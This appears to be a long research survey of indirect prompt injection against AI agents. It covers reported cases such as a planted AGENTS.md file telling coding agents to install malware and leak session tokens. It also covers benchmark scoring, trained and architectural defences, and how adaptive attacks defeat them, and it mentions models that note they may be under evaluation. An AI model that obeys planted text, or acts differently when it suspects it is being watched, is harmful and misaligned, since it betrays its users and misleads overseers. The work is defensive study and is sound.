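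In Unit 42's best-known case, a scammer tried 24 versions of an instruction on one page, all meant to get a scam advert past an AI reviewer. But Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on an AI advert reviewer in use.

A case reported by late October 2026 came closer to harm. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the company Forever Security reported finding a planted file named AGENTS.md, the name programmers use for standing instructions to coding agents, in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file looked like engineering notes but contained instructions for the agent to install malware and send out session tokens, which let someone use an account without its password. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage, and that the same method worked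 in its own tests on OpenAI's Codex and on Claude Code.

The company could not establish how the file arrived, but suspects that a compromised website made the browser download it. This attack reached a real user's computer, unlike planted text that a researcher finds in an archive. But the account comes from a single security company and does not identify anyone who suffered a serious loss.

The malicious skills in the ClawHavoc campaign stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, so they are better evidence of criminal use. But someone had to install those skills first, so we can't infer much from them about how often a stranger succeeds with only an email or a web page.

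### Writing for a reader who may be an AI

Some people plant text because they suspect that an AI will judge their work. Unit 42 cites a Guardian report from July 2025 that scientists had hidden instructions in academic papers to get positive reviews. A scientist who does this cannot know whether the reviewer will use an AI system, but adding a sentence takes almost no effort, and a human reviewer may never notice it. Scientists who do this risk their reputations, because their names are on the papers and anyone can search the files later.

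Job applicants have the same motive. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 texts on 23 hosts that promoted a candidate to AI screening systems. Unit 42's list includes a personal website with an instruction for AI systems to label its owner as extremely qualified. Some employers also put instructions in application forms, typically asking any AI to include a particular word in its answer, to catch applicants who have an agent fill in the form.

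Companies that plant text to detect agents can also overreach. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported that the company had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud said the prompts were part of its anti-abuse measures and that it would stop sending them. A study that sorted planted texts by their writers' stated purpose might classify these prompts as defensive, although they asked for the same kind of information an attacker would want.

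These writers are easier to identify than criminals because their names are on the paper, the application or the service, so they are probably overrepresented among known cases.

### First in the ranking, with few incidents

The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the ten greatest security risks in applications built on language models. In August 2026 it ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that prompt injection would not have made the top ten if the ranking had been based only on the number of recorded incidents.

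The two results can both be right because OWASP combined a vote with a count of incidents. According to Cyber Security News, OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. It gave these data a weight of about 25% and a vote among practitioners about 75%. A risk that wins the vote can therefore stay near the top with hardly any incidents. Invicti (2026), a security company, quotes OWASP as saying it learned more where the vote and the data disagreed than where they agreed.

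OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but OWASP could give the same explanation if the risk were small. One test would be to look at poorly defended systems. The website chatbots described earlier often had poor protection, and some shops had already exposed theirs to text written by customers. If good defences keep the count low, such chatbots should have many incidents. Only 13 of the texts that Khodayari and colleagues collected tried to steal data, and most of those targeted customer-support agents.

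Databases may also undercount injections because of how they classify incidents. If an injected instruction makes an assistant reveal private data, the person recording the case may know about the leak but not its cause. OWASP ranks sensitive information disclosure second, as a separate risk, and the vote and the incident data agreed closely on it. Some of those disclosures may have begun with an injection, although Coker says they usually involve data that users entered by accident.

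The ranking also covers direct injection, so it does not isolate the risk from attackers who can only write content. It is best read as a measure of where practitioners expect serious damage, not as evidence that attacks are already frequent. A team designing a new agent still has good reason to take that expectation seriously, because the agent may have powers that few systems had when the recorded incidents happened.

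### Why the record is so thin

One explanation is that few agents can do anything useful for a criminal. Google says that in the past, even a compromised AI system often could not carry out a harmful action reliably. This seems to be changing. In a survey by the security company Menlo, reported in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, 36% of consumers had given an agent access to their email, 33% to a web browser and 20% to financial accounts. These percentages may be lower for the whole population if the survey concentrated on people who already use agents. Even so, the explanation is now weaker for the theft of emails than for the theft of money.

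Poor detection could also hide attacks. The large searches cover the public web, while EchoLeak and ShadowLeak used private email, and ShadowLeak might have left no trace on the victim's side. Forcepoint notes that security articles contain the same phrases as attacks, so an alarm that only looks for those phrases is unreliable. Attacks could therefore go unnoticed, but that isn't evidence that many have. People tend to notice missing money even if they don't know how it was taken, so poor detection explains a lack of known data thefts better than a lack of known payment fraud.

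The third explanation is that criminals have cheaper ways to make money. Google argues that attackers weigh costs against benefits and used to regard indirect injection as exotic and difficult. EchoLeak, for example, took months of preparation. Zscaler's results allow a rough estimate of what the $3 scam could earn. If visiting agents used the 26 models equally often and had the same freedom to pay as the test agent, the average income per visit would be

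(4 / 26) × $3 ≈ $0.46

If only 20% of the agents could make payments, the scammer would earn about $0.09 per agent visit and would need around 11,000 visits to earn $1,000. Spending limits and requests for approval would reduce the income further. The scammer also asked human visitors for the same payment, which suggests that agents alone were not yet a dependable source of money.

That calculation would change quickly if agents with access to payments became common or if attacks became cheaper to prepare. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, partly because criminals can now use agents to automate their work.

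## Can a model learn to ignore planted instructions?

Developers have taught models to ignore most planted instructions, but nobody has shown that a model will ignore all of them. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a July 2026 comparison in which attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and in 16.5% against Muse Spark, the best model from another company. Such rates depend on the attacker as well as the model, so they are hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts, the attacker's knowledge and the kind of agent under attack.

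### How a test keeps score

Several experiments described earlier used the benchmark AgentDojo. As Hofer and colleagues explain, it simulates four kinds of work: office tasks, banking, travel booking and Slack, a workplace chat service. Each test combines an honest request, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outsider. The planted text goes where a stranger could have written it, for example in the body of an email. A program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved, so nobody has to judge the agent's wording.

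A defence also has to let the agent do its job, since an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Researchers therefore count how many honest tasks the agent completes, both with and without an attack. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, combine the two aims in a reward for training agents:

r = U × (1 − A)

Here U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's task and 0 otherwise. The agent gets the reward only if it completes the user's task and doesn't carry out the attacker's. If it stops halfway because a document looks suspicious, it gets no reward.

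Attack success on AgentDojo varies widely with the kind of work. Chen and colleagues used a program that revises the planted text after each failure. Averaged over four models, it succeeded in 53.7% of banking cases, 36.4% of Slack cases and 11.1% of office cases. They suggest that the banking and Slack rates are higher because the attacker's goals there look more like things a user might ask for.

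### What each method assumes

| Method | What the defender changes | What it assumes about the content writer |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Trains the model to rank messages by source | The planted text arrives with a low rank, and its wording can't make the model forget that |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text in the prompt | The writer can't imitate the marks or persuade the model to disregard them |
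| StruQ and SecAlign | Reserve special tokens for data and train the model to respect them | The writer can't insert those tokens or find text that overcomes the training |
| CounterSteer | Alters the model's internal activations while it reads tool results | The text arrives in a tool result, and the user has not told the agent to obey it |
| Detectors | Screen content before the model reads it | The planted text looks different from honest text |

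Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, give a formula that helps to compare these methods. Let q be the probability that the forbidden content is still visible to the model after the defence has done its work. The risk is then

R = q × p_open + (1 − q) × p_closed

where p_open is the chance of a violation when the content is visible and p_closed the chance when it is not. A detector works by lowering q. The other four methods leave the planted text in the context, so q stays at 1 and all the protection has to come from a lower p_open. Alpay and Alpay describe a mark in the prompt as a request that the model respect a boundary, which is different from enforcing one. Their own experiments used two very small models and say little about current products, but the distinction doesn't depend on a model's size.

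### Training a model to rank its sources

In 2024, OpenAI described its instruction hierarchy, a method of training a model on conversations with conflicting messages so that it learns to follow the operator over the user and the user over a tool result. OpenAI has not published its implementation, but Pandya and colleagues say it uses the same principles as StruQ and SecAlign, two open systems that researchers can inspect.

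StruQ starts with a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions. It reserves special tokens to mark the start and end of data, then trains the model on examples of following a legitimate instruction and examples of ignoring an instruction inside the data. When the model is in use, a filter deletes the reserved tokens from any outside text, so an attacker can't fake the end of the data section. SecAlign uses similar tokens and a similar filter, but starts with a model that already follows instructions and trains it to prefer responses that obey the trusted instruction over responses that obey the planted one.

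StruQ and SecAlign both reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks to nearly zero. But GCG, an automated search that uses the model's weights to choose which tokens to swap, succeeded against StruQ in about 60% of cases and almost never against SecAlign.

Pandya and colleagues suspected that SecAlign did well because GCG was a weak attack. They compared GCG with a version that chose its swaps without guidance from the model's weights, and the two made almost the same progress. Hofer and colleagues later found that in agents, too, random swaps worked about as well as guided ones. A defence that withstands GCG may therefore have been tested against little more than trial and error.

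Pandya and colleagues then designed a search for text that draws the model's attention to the planted instruction. Attention is how a model weighs the earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The search beat SecAlign in 75% of cases on a Mistral model and 57% on Llama 3. The attacker had the model's weights and the full context, which few people who send a hostile email have. The attacker could also add up to 25 tokens before the instruction, after it or both, compared with 20 in SecAlign's own tests.

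An attacker who sees only the agent's responses can also defeat a trained hierarchy. OpenAI built the instruction hierarchy into its open model gpt-oss-20b, which He and colleagues attacked on 40 AgentDojo cases. One search method, TAP, succeeded in 50% of them within 250 attempts per case, and another, GENETIC, succeeded in 92.5% within 248. But these cases were unusually hard to defend. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already worked in those cases against another, unprotected model.

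### Marking outside text

Spotlighting needs no training. The software puts markers around a web page or email and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. It adds little overhead and works with any model, and Microsoft uses it together with a detector called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

The effect of spotlighting, or marking tool results, varies widely. Chen and colleagues found that it cut the success rate of their adaptive attack on a DeepSeek model from 47.8% to 18.8%. In tests by He and colleagues of five fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, spotlighting reduced the average success rate only from 33.3% to 29.1%. It made almost no difference to an attack that imitates the format of a chat, which succeeded in 45.7% of cases with spotlighting and 46.2% without. Repeating the user's request after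 each tool result worked better in the same tests, lowering the average to 17.1%, perhaps because the request was then the last thing the model read.

### Changing activations

CounterSteer, which Russinovich developed at Microsoft, works inside the model. As a model reads, it represents each token at each layer as a vector, a long list of numbers. Russinovich looked for a direction in these vectors that goes with treating text as an instruction. To find candidates, he took the difference between the average vectors in cases where the model followed a planted instruction and in otherwise matching cases where it didn't. He kept a direction only if subtracting it made the model follow planted instructions less often and adding it made the model follow them more often. Most candidate directions failed, including some that distinguished attacks from ordinary text very well.

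When the finished system reads a tool result, it changes the vector h of every token at a few chosen layers to

h′ = ‖h‖ × (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here d is the direction, σ measures how much text normally varies along it, and α is the dose. The division and the factor ‖h‖ keep the vector's original length, so the edit only turns it. For example, with vectors of two numbers instead of thousands, if h is (3, 4), d is (0, 1) and ασ is 4, the subtraction gives (3, 0), and restoring the length gives (5, 0). The system applies this edit to every tool result, so an attacker has no detector to fool. But only someone who runs the model can use the method, because customers who reach a model over the internet can't change its activations.

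On five open models, CounterSteer cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%. With the defence, the agents still completed 93–100% as many honest tasks as without it.

### Screening for attacks

A detector is usually a smaller model trained to recognise planted instructions. When it flags a tool result, the software removes the text before the agent reads it. This can remove the legitimate part of an email along with the attack, leaving the agent without the content it needs.

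Russinovich compared several defences on gpt-oss-20b, using the same 180 AgentDojo cases for each. PromptGuard-2, DeBERTa and PIGuard are detectors.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Honest tasks completed, as a share of the undefended agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 42.0% | 92.5% |
| PromptGuard-2 | 20.5% | 100% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% |
| DeBERTa | 3.4% | 47.2% |
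| PIGuard | 1.1% | 58.2% |

PIGuard stopped nearly every attack, but it made the agent fail two-fifths of the legitimate tasks it could otherwise complete. PromptGuard-2 didn't reduce the agent's success on those tasks, but it let through many more attacks. Russinovich ran this comparison to evaluate his own defence, so another team should repeat it before anyone relies on the exact ranking.

He and colleagues' results conflict with part of it. Qwen3-4B completed slightly more clean tasks with PIGuard (63.9%) than without it (61.9%). PIGuard reduced the share of users' tasks completed only when there was an attack, from 44.5% to 33.8%. The two studies used different models, and a detector may also raise more false alarms with one agent's tool results than with another's. A company would have to measure the detector's effect on task completion in its own traffic.

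Some detectors check the agent's behaviour instead of the wording of the text. MELON, for example, runs the agent again with the user's request hidden. If the agent still makes the same tool call, the instruction probably came from the outside text. In He and colleagues' tests, MELON cut the average success of fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B from 33.3% to 3.9%, but the share of clean tasks completed fell from 61.9% to 54.6%. Legitimate tool calls often depend on what the agent has just read, and MELON can block those too.

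### When the attacker adapts

The fixed attacks in these tests existed before the defence did, but a real attacker can study the defence first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection by tuning several kinds of automated search to each one and also using human attackers. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the papers that introduced the defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

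Russinovich tested CounterSteer similarly with AutoDojo, a program that keeps rewriting planted text against the defended agent. After six rounds, AutoDojo succeeded in 67.3% of cases on gpt-oss-20b without a defence and 17.5% with CounterSteer. On Qwen3-30B, the rates were 73.0% and 18.8%. PromptGuard-2, which had more than halved the success of fixed attacks, gave almost no protection against AutoDojo. Rewriting added little against CounterSteer, because most of the successes came from the four texts AutoDojo started with.

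Training a model to ignore planted instructions doesn't help when the user wants the agent to follow the document. One successful attack text was a false item on a bill, with no instruction in it. The user had asked the agent to pay the bill, and it did. In 36 of the 180 AgentDojo cases, the user's own request tells the agent to act on what it finds in a document. Every successful fixed attack on gpt-oss-20b in Russinovich's main run with CounterSteer was one of these cases.

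CounterSteer is weaker against parameter manipulation, such as changing the recipient of a message. Russinovich tried 24 wordings on each of 18 such cases. At least one wording worked in all 18 cases without a defence, in 13 with CounterSteer, and in only one with SecAlign, though SecAlign's training had included the same styles of wording. The most effective wordings against CounterSteer were bland corrections with no tone of authority.

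An attacker's search that used the model's weights and CounterSteer's exact direction succeeded in surprisingly few cases, two of 52. This is better evidence than a test that keeps the defence secret, but the search was a version of GCG, so the doubts about GCG apply here as well.

### What people try

In public competitions, people rather than a search program look for attacks that work. Contestants in LLMail-Inject, held in 2025, made about 461,000 attempts to write emails that would make an assistant send a message the user had not asked for. Russinovich replayed the 2,018 different texts that had worked from start to finish on gpt-oss-20b, in 2,052 tests. The texts succeeded 128 times without a defence and never with CounterSteer.

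The 128 successes are only 6% of the tests, even though every text had beaten some system in the competition. Texts that beat one of the competition's models worked on another only 14.3% of the time. A collection of old attacks is therefore an easy test for a new model. The contestants had adapted their emails to the defences they faced, but nobody adapted them to CounterSteer for the replay.

Hofer and colleagues cite another large public contest, on indirect injection against agents. In it, agents across model families remained vulnerable, but attacks on open models often failed on the leading commercial ones. The entries also improved later attacks. The contest's researchers sorted them into 27 strategies, which Chen and colleagues used as starting points for their own program.

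An attack's success also depends on the model used to write it. Hofer and colleagues attacked agents running on GPT-5 with planted text designed to work across many tasks. Against these same agents, text written by GPT-5-mini succeeded in 0.4% of runs, and text written by GPT-5 succeeded in 4.7%. Crude claims of authority mostly failed, and the successful texts worked with the user's task instead of trying to cancel it. Attacks on a model may therefore succeed more often after its release, even if the model doesn't change, because attackers get better models to write with.

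### More training attacks, a weaker defence

If new attacks keep appearing, developers can generate thousands of them and train the model to resist them. He et al. tested whether training on more attacks helps. They ran two attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks and collected every planted text that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 texts, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

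They then trained two small models on each collection, using two methods. In supervised training, the model copies the actions it took when there was no attack. In reinforcement learning, it tries the task and receives the reward described earlier. The researchers tested each trained model with three attacks not used in its training: a fixed one and the TAP and GENETIC searches. The table shows the highest of the three success rates and includes a third collection from PIPETTE, the researchers' own program.

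| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's texts | PISmith's texts | PIPETTE's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings. But each rate comes from only 40 cases, so 25.0% and 27.5% differ by one case. The only large gap is in the first row, where PISmith's texts led to 19 successful attacks and RL-Hammer's to 11. The last column shows that size alone did no harm, because PIPETTE's collections were the largest.

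The researchers think variety explains the result. An attack program earns a reward for any success, so once it finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it tends to repeat that trick in new words. The earlier programs had checks against repetition, but these compared only wording. PIPETTE uses a language model to describe how each successful text misleads the agent, keeps a list of the methods found so far, and gives an extra reward for a successful text whose method isn't on the list. He and colleagues have not compared these descriptions with human judgement. The collections also differed in size.

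Similarly, *AutoPI* (2026) cites an experiment in which developers added many automatically generated attacks to a model's training. The attacks clustered around two templates, and the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

Training also made Llama-3.1-8B worse at clean AgentDojo tasks. It completed 40.2% of them before training, 15.5% after supervised training on RL-Hammer's texts, and 16.5% after training on PISmith's. Much of its apparent resistance may have been a reluctance to act. PIPETTE's full method avoids most of this loss by judging individual tokens. During training, it calculates how likely each token would be if the agent had been told to ignore the planted text, and how likely if it had been told to obey. It then rewards tokens that are more likely in the first case. With this method, Llama completed 41.2% of clean tasks and Qwen3-4B 64.9%,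 both slightly more than before training.

Against the same searches of about 250 attempts, PIPETTE cut GENETIC's success rate from 92.5% to 10% on gpt-oss-20b and from 70% to 5% on the larger Qwen3.6-27B. A small model wrote the attacks without being told how PIPETTE works. Hofer and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini suggests that a stronger attacker would do better.

### Where current models stand

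Leading commercial models resist planted instructions far better than the small open models used in most of these experiments. The July 2026 comparison used the security company Gray Swan's general test of indirect injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the figure for Opus 4.8.

| Model | Attack success rate within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
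| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Luna resisted all 40 of the original office attacks in the study of the nine dimensions, but here attacks succeeded against it in more than two-fifths of cases. The earlier test used fixed attacks from a well-known benchmark, which a developer may have trained the model to resist.

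The kind of agent can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. As a coding agent in a restricted environment, the model resisted all 200 injection attempts without extra protection. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with Anthropic's safeguards.

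Opus 5 improved on this, at least in browsers. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's tests of browser agents produced no successful attack in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that browser agents will meet, the result would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. They aren't a random sample, because nobody knows what future attackers will write.

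Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, says that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports. It also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Training can produce such trade-offs. *AutoPI* mentions developers who trained a model to recognise injections in tool results and found that early versions became more likely to follow instructions in text the user had pasted.

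TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 also had low failure rates for direct injection in OpenAI's own tests, but higher ones when the attack came through tools and outside content. A model's resistance to attacks typed into a chat is therefore poor evidence of how it will handle instructions planted in a stranger's email.

Much of the protection in a finished product comes from outside the model. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in its browser extension, it published success rates for an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against the model alone, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. The previous model, Sonnet 4.5, had a rate of 13.8% on its own, so the improved safeguards lowered the rate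 by more percentage points than the change of model did.

A newer difficulty is that models may notice they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, mentioned that they might be under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's remark is about safety testing in general, but it applies to injection tests if a model is more careful when the emails it reads look invented.

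### A hundred attempts

A content writer can plant more than one text. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a probability p of 1% of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after a hundred and 95% after three hundred. An attacker who keeps sending emails is therefore likely to succeed eventually, even if the risk from any one email sounds negligible.

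Published results show that attempts are not independent. The last column below applies the formula to each model's single-attempt rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the figures for Opus 4.5, which also come from a Gray Swan test.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
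| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, screen control without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |

The measured rates are lower because cases differ. Some user tasks are easy to attack, and an early attempt succeeds. On others, the model resists nearly every attempt. In about two-thirds of the Opus 4.5 cases, the first ten attempts all failed, and in more than half of those, the next 90 failed too. The 63% for Opus 4.5 matches the textbook figure for a 1% success rate per attempt only by coincidence.

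Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time on average, but its success rate is 2% on half of all tasks and zero on the other half. With a hundred attempts per task, it succeeds at least once on 87% of the vulnerable tasks and none of the others, or 43% of all tasks. If the rate were 1% on every task, that figure would be 63%. In the extreme case, where the attack always succeeds on one task in a hundred and never on the rest, a hundred attempts succeed on no more tasks than one attempt does.

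Hofer and colleagues' results for GPT-5 show the same effect with almost identical averages. Text designed for one task succeeded in 4.5% of runs, and text designed for many tasks in 4.7%. The researchers tested four planted texts in each case and ran each text six times. The task-specific texts succeeded at least once in about 14% of cases and the general ones in 30%, so the task-specific successes were concentrated in fewer cases.

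An attacker who learns from failure can also do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to succeed. Chen and colleagues' program relied on this. If an attacker practises on a public product, the laboratory's hundred attempts may correspond to a week of private practice followed by one email.

For an attack on many people, the average number of successes is n × p, the number of attempts times the average success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. If 10,000 agents read a planted text and the average rate is 1%, the attacker can expect 100 successes. Dependence only affects how much the actual number varies around that average. When most of the agents run the same model, one text may work on nearly all of them or on none.

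The percentages also count different things. Anthropic's 1.4% for Opus 4.5 is the share of individual attacks that succeeded. With 100 independent attempts at that rate, an attacker would succeed at least once in about 76% of environments. The true share of environments was probably lower, for the reasons above, but it can't have been lower than 1.4%. Gray Swan's 2.0% for Opus 5 is the rate of success within 15 attempts, so Opus 5's result is much better even though the two numbers are similar.

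### What a low rate is worth

There is a strong case that this is real progress. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell by nearly two-thirds on the same test. Lower rates also reduce what a criminal can earn, so many attacks would stop being worth the effort long before they became impossible. The $3 licence scam described earlier might bring in about $0.46 per agent visit. If agents paid 1% of the time, a visit would bring in $0.03, and the scammer would need about 33,000 visits to earn $1,000.

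But a low attack success rate applies only to the attacks and tasks tested, and a text nobody has tried may still work. StruQ, SecAlign and the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* show how quickly a near-zero rate can rise when someone designs an attack against a specific defence. Anthropic wrote that a 1% rate still represents "meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune, and OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Schneier on Security reported the good results for Opus 5 and agreed that developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks, but called prevention impossible in the general case.

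Whether an attack success rate is acceptable therefore depends on how much harm one successful attack could do. Suppose a company's agents read 10,000 hostile texts a year and obey one in a thousand, so the company should expect about ten hijacked tasks a year. If the worst an agent can do is issue a $20 refund, the company would lose about $200 a year, which it may reasonably accept. If an agent can send the whole customer database to a stranger, even one hijacked task a year is too many.

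## How can an agent be built so that planted text does little harm?

Developers can assume that an agent will sometimes obey planted text and limit what it can do when that happens. David C suggests judging an agent by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. For the online shop's support agent, that means asking what would happen if every customer who can file a ticket could also issue refunds. He also repeats a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger who sends an email has no right to search the recipient's mailbox, so an agent that reads the email should lose its ability to search the mailbox.

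The rule, applied strictly, would make most email assistants useless, because people want them to read a stranger's message and then look up an old file or check the calendar. Researchers have therefore looked for designs that allow some of this without letting the stranger control what the assistant does.

### Three conditions for data theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent can access private data, it reads content an attacker may have written, and it can send data out. An ordinary email assistant meets all three, since the mailbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can send mail. In the Pacman demonstration, a single GitHub server supplied all three.

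Removing any one of the conditions prevents the theft. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such leaks between 2023 and 2025, and says that the companies promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data had taken out. Those fixes didn't require the model to get better at recognising planted text.

No company can do this for users who combine tools from different suppliers. One tool may open the user's files and another may fetch web pages, and neither supplier controls the combination. Willison advises these users to avoid having all three conditions at once.

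The three conditions describe only data theft. A customer can get a false refund from the shop's agent without any private data leaving the company.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also covers cases like the refund. It recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent.

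Meta applies the rule to an assistant that reads, summarises and answers email. Meta's account does not include the last two columns of the table.

| Property removed | How | What the user loses | What an attacker could still try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from strangers | Write from a friend's stolen account |
| Private data | The assistant works in a test environment with no real mail | Almost everything | Have it send spam, if it can reach real people |
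| Free action | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Some speed | Distort a summary, or slip something past the person checking |

For a real mailbox, only the last option keeps most of the assistant's value. Other agents can work under different limits. A research agent can browse the web in a browser where the user isn't logged in to anything, and a company's coding agent can be restricted to reading material from known authors.

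An agent can also change which two properties it has during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first searches the web without access to private data, then gains access to internal systems but permanently loses the ability to communicate. Any planted text it picked up on the web is still in its context, but it can no longer make the agent send data out.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison, writing as simonw (2025), welcomed Meta's rule because it covers changes an agent makes as well as data theft. He then objected on Hacker News that Meta's diagram marks untrusted input combined with the power to change things as safe, though that pair can do harm without any private data. An agent that fills in web forms, for example, could post abuse or place false orders. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta says that the rule doesn't deal with less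 serious effects, such as misinformation in an answer, and that people may approve a warning without reading it.

### Separating the planner from the reader

These rules treat the agent as one unit, which either has read untrusted text or hasn't. In April 2023, Willison proposed splitting it into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the software stores the summary under a name such as $email-summary-1. The privileged model can then have the software display $email-summary-1 without reading the summary itself.

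Planted text can therefore mislead the quarantined model but can't make it send anything. The privileged model can send things, but the planted text never reaches it.

The pattern has a flaw, which researchers at Google DeepMind described two years later. Suppose the user wants to send a file to Bob, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in some meeting notes. If an attacker has planted instructions in the notes, that model may return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model will send the file there without seeing the address.

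### One request through CaMeL

The same researchers designed CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", to repair this flaw. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. Take the request "Send Bob the file named in the meeting notes", where the notes also contain Bob's address. The privileged model first writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. In simplified form, with invented function names, it might look like this:

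```
notes   = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
name    = ask_reader("Which file did Bob ask for?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
file    = fetch_file(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=file)
```

At this point nothing has read the notes. The program already contains every step the agent will take, so text in the notes can't add another.

CaMeL's interpreter then runs the program line by line, labeling each value with where it came from and who may read it. If a value is computed from another, its label also includes the other value's origins. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, though they differ from the file references that Hardy proposed for the confused deputy.

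| Value | Computed from | Who could have influenced it |
|---|---|---|
| notes | The notes file | Anyone who can edit the notes |
| name | notes | Anyone who can edit the notes |
| address | notes | Anyone who can edit the notes |
| file | The user's drive, using name | The file's authors, and anyone who can edit the notes, because they can change which file it is |

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, which always allows reading the notes but allows sending an email only to a trusted recipient. The address came from the notes, and passing through the quarantined model doesn't make it trusted. If the user's policy already accepts the address, the email goes out. Otherwise, CaMeL can ask the user to approve it.

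Three attacks on the notes show how much each design protects.

| What the attacker writes in the notes | Two-model pattern | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| An order to send every file to an outsider | The privileged model never reads it | The program has no such step |
| The attacker's address in place of Bob's | The attacker gets the file | The interpreter blocks the email or asks the user |
| The name of a different file | Bob gets the wrong file | Bob gets the wrong file, unless the policy bars him from reading it |

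The CaMeL paper says the design "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark" while giving strong guarantees against unintended actions and data theft. It also says that prompt injection is not fully solved, because someone has to write and maintain the policies and users can tire of being asked for approval. The design could also improve privacy. The quarantined model has the easier job, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it, and the company that runs the privileged model would see only the user's request.

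### Labels in FIDES

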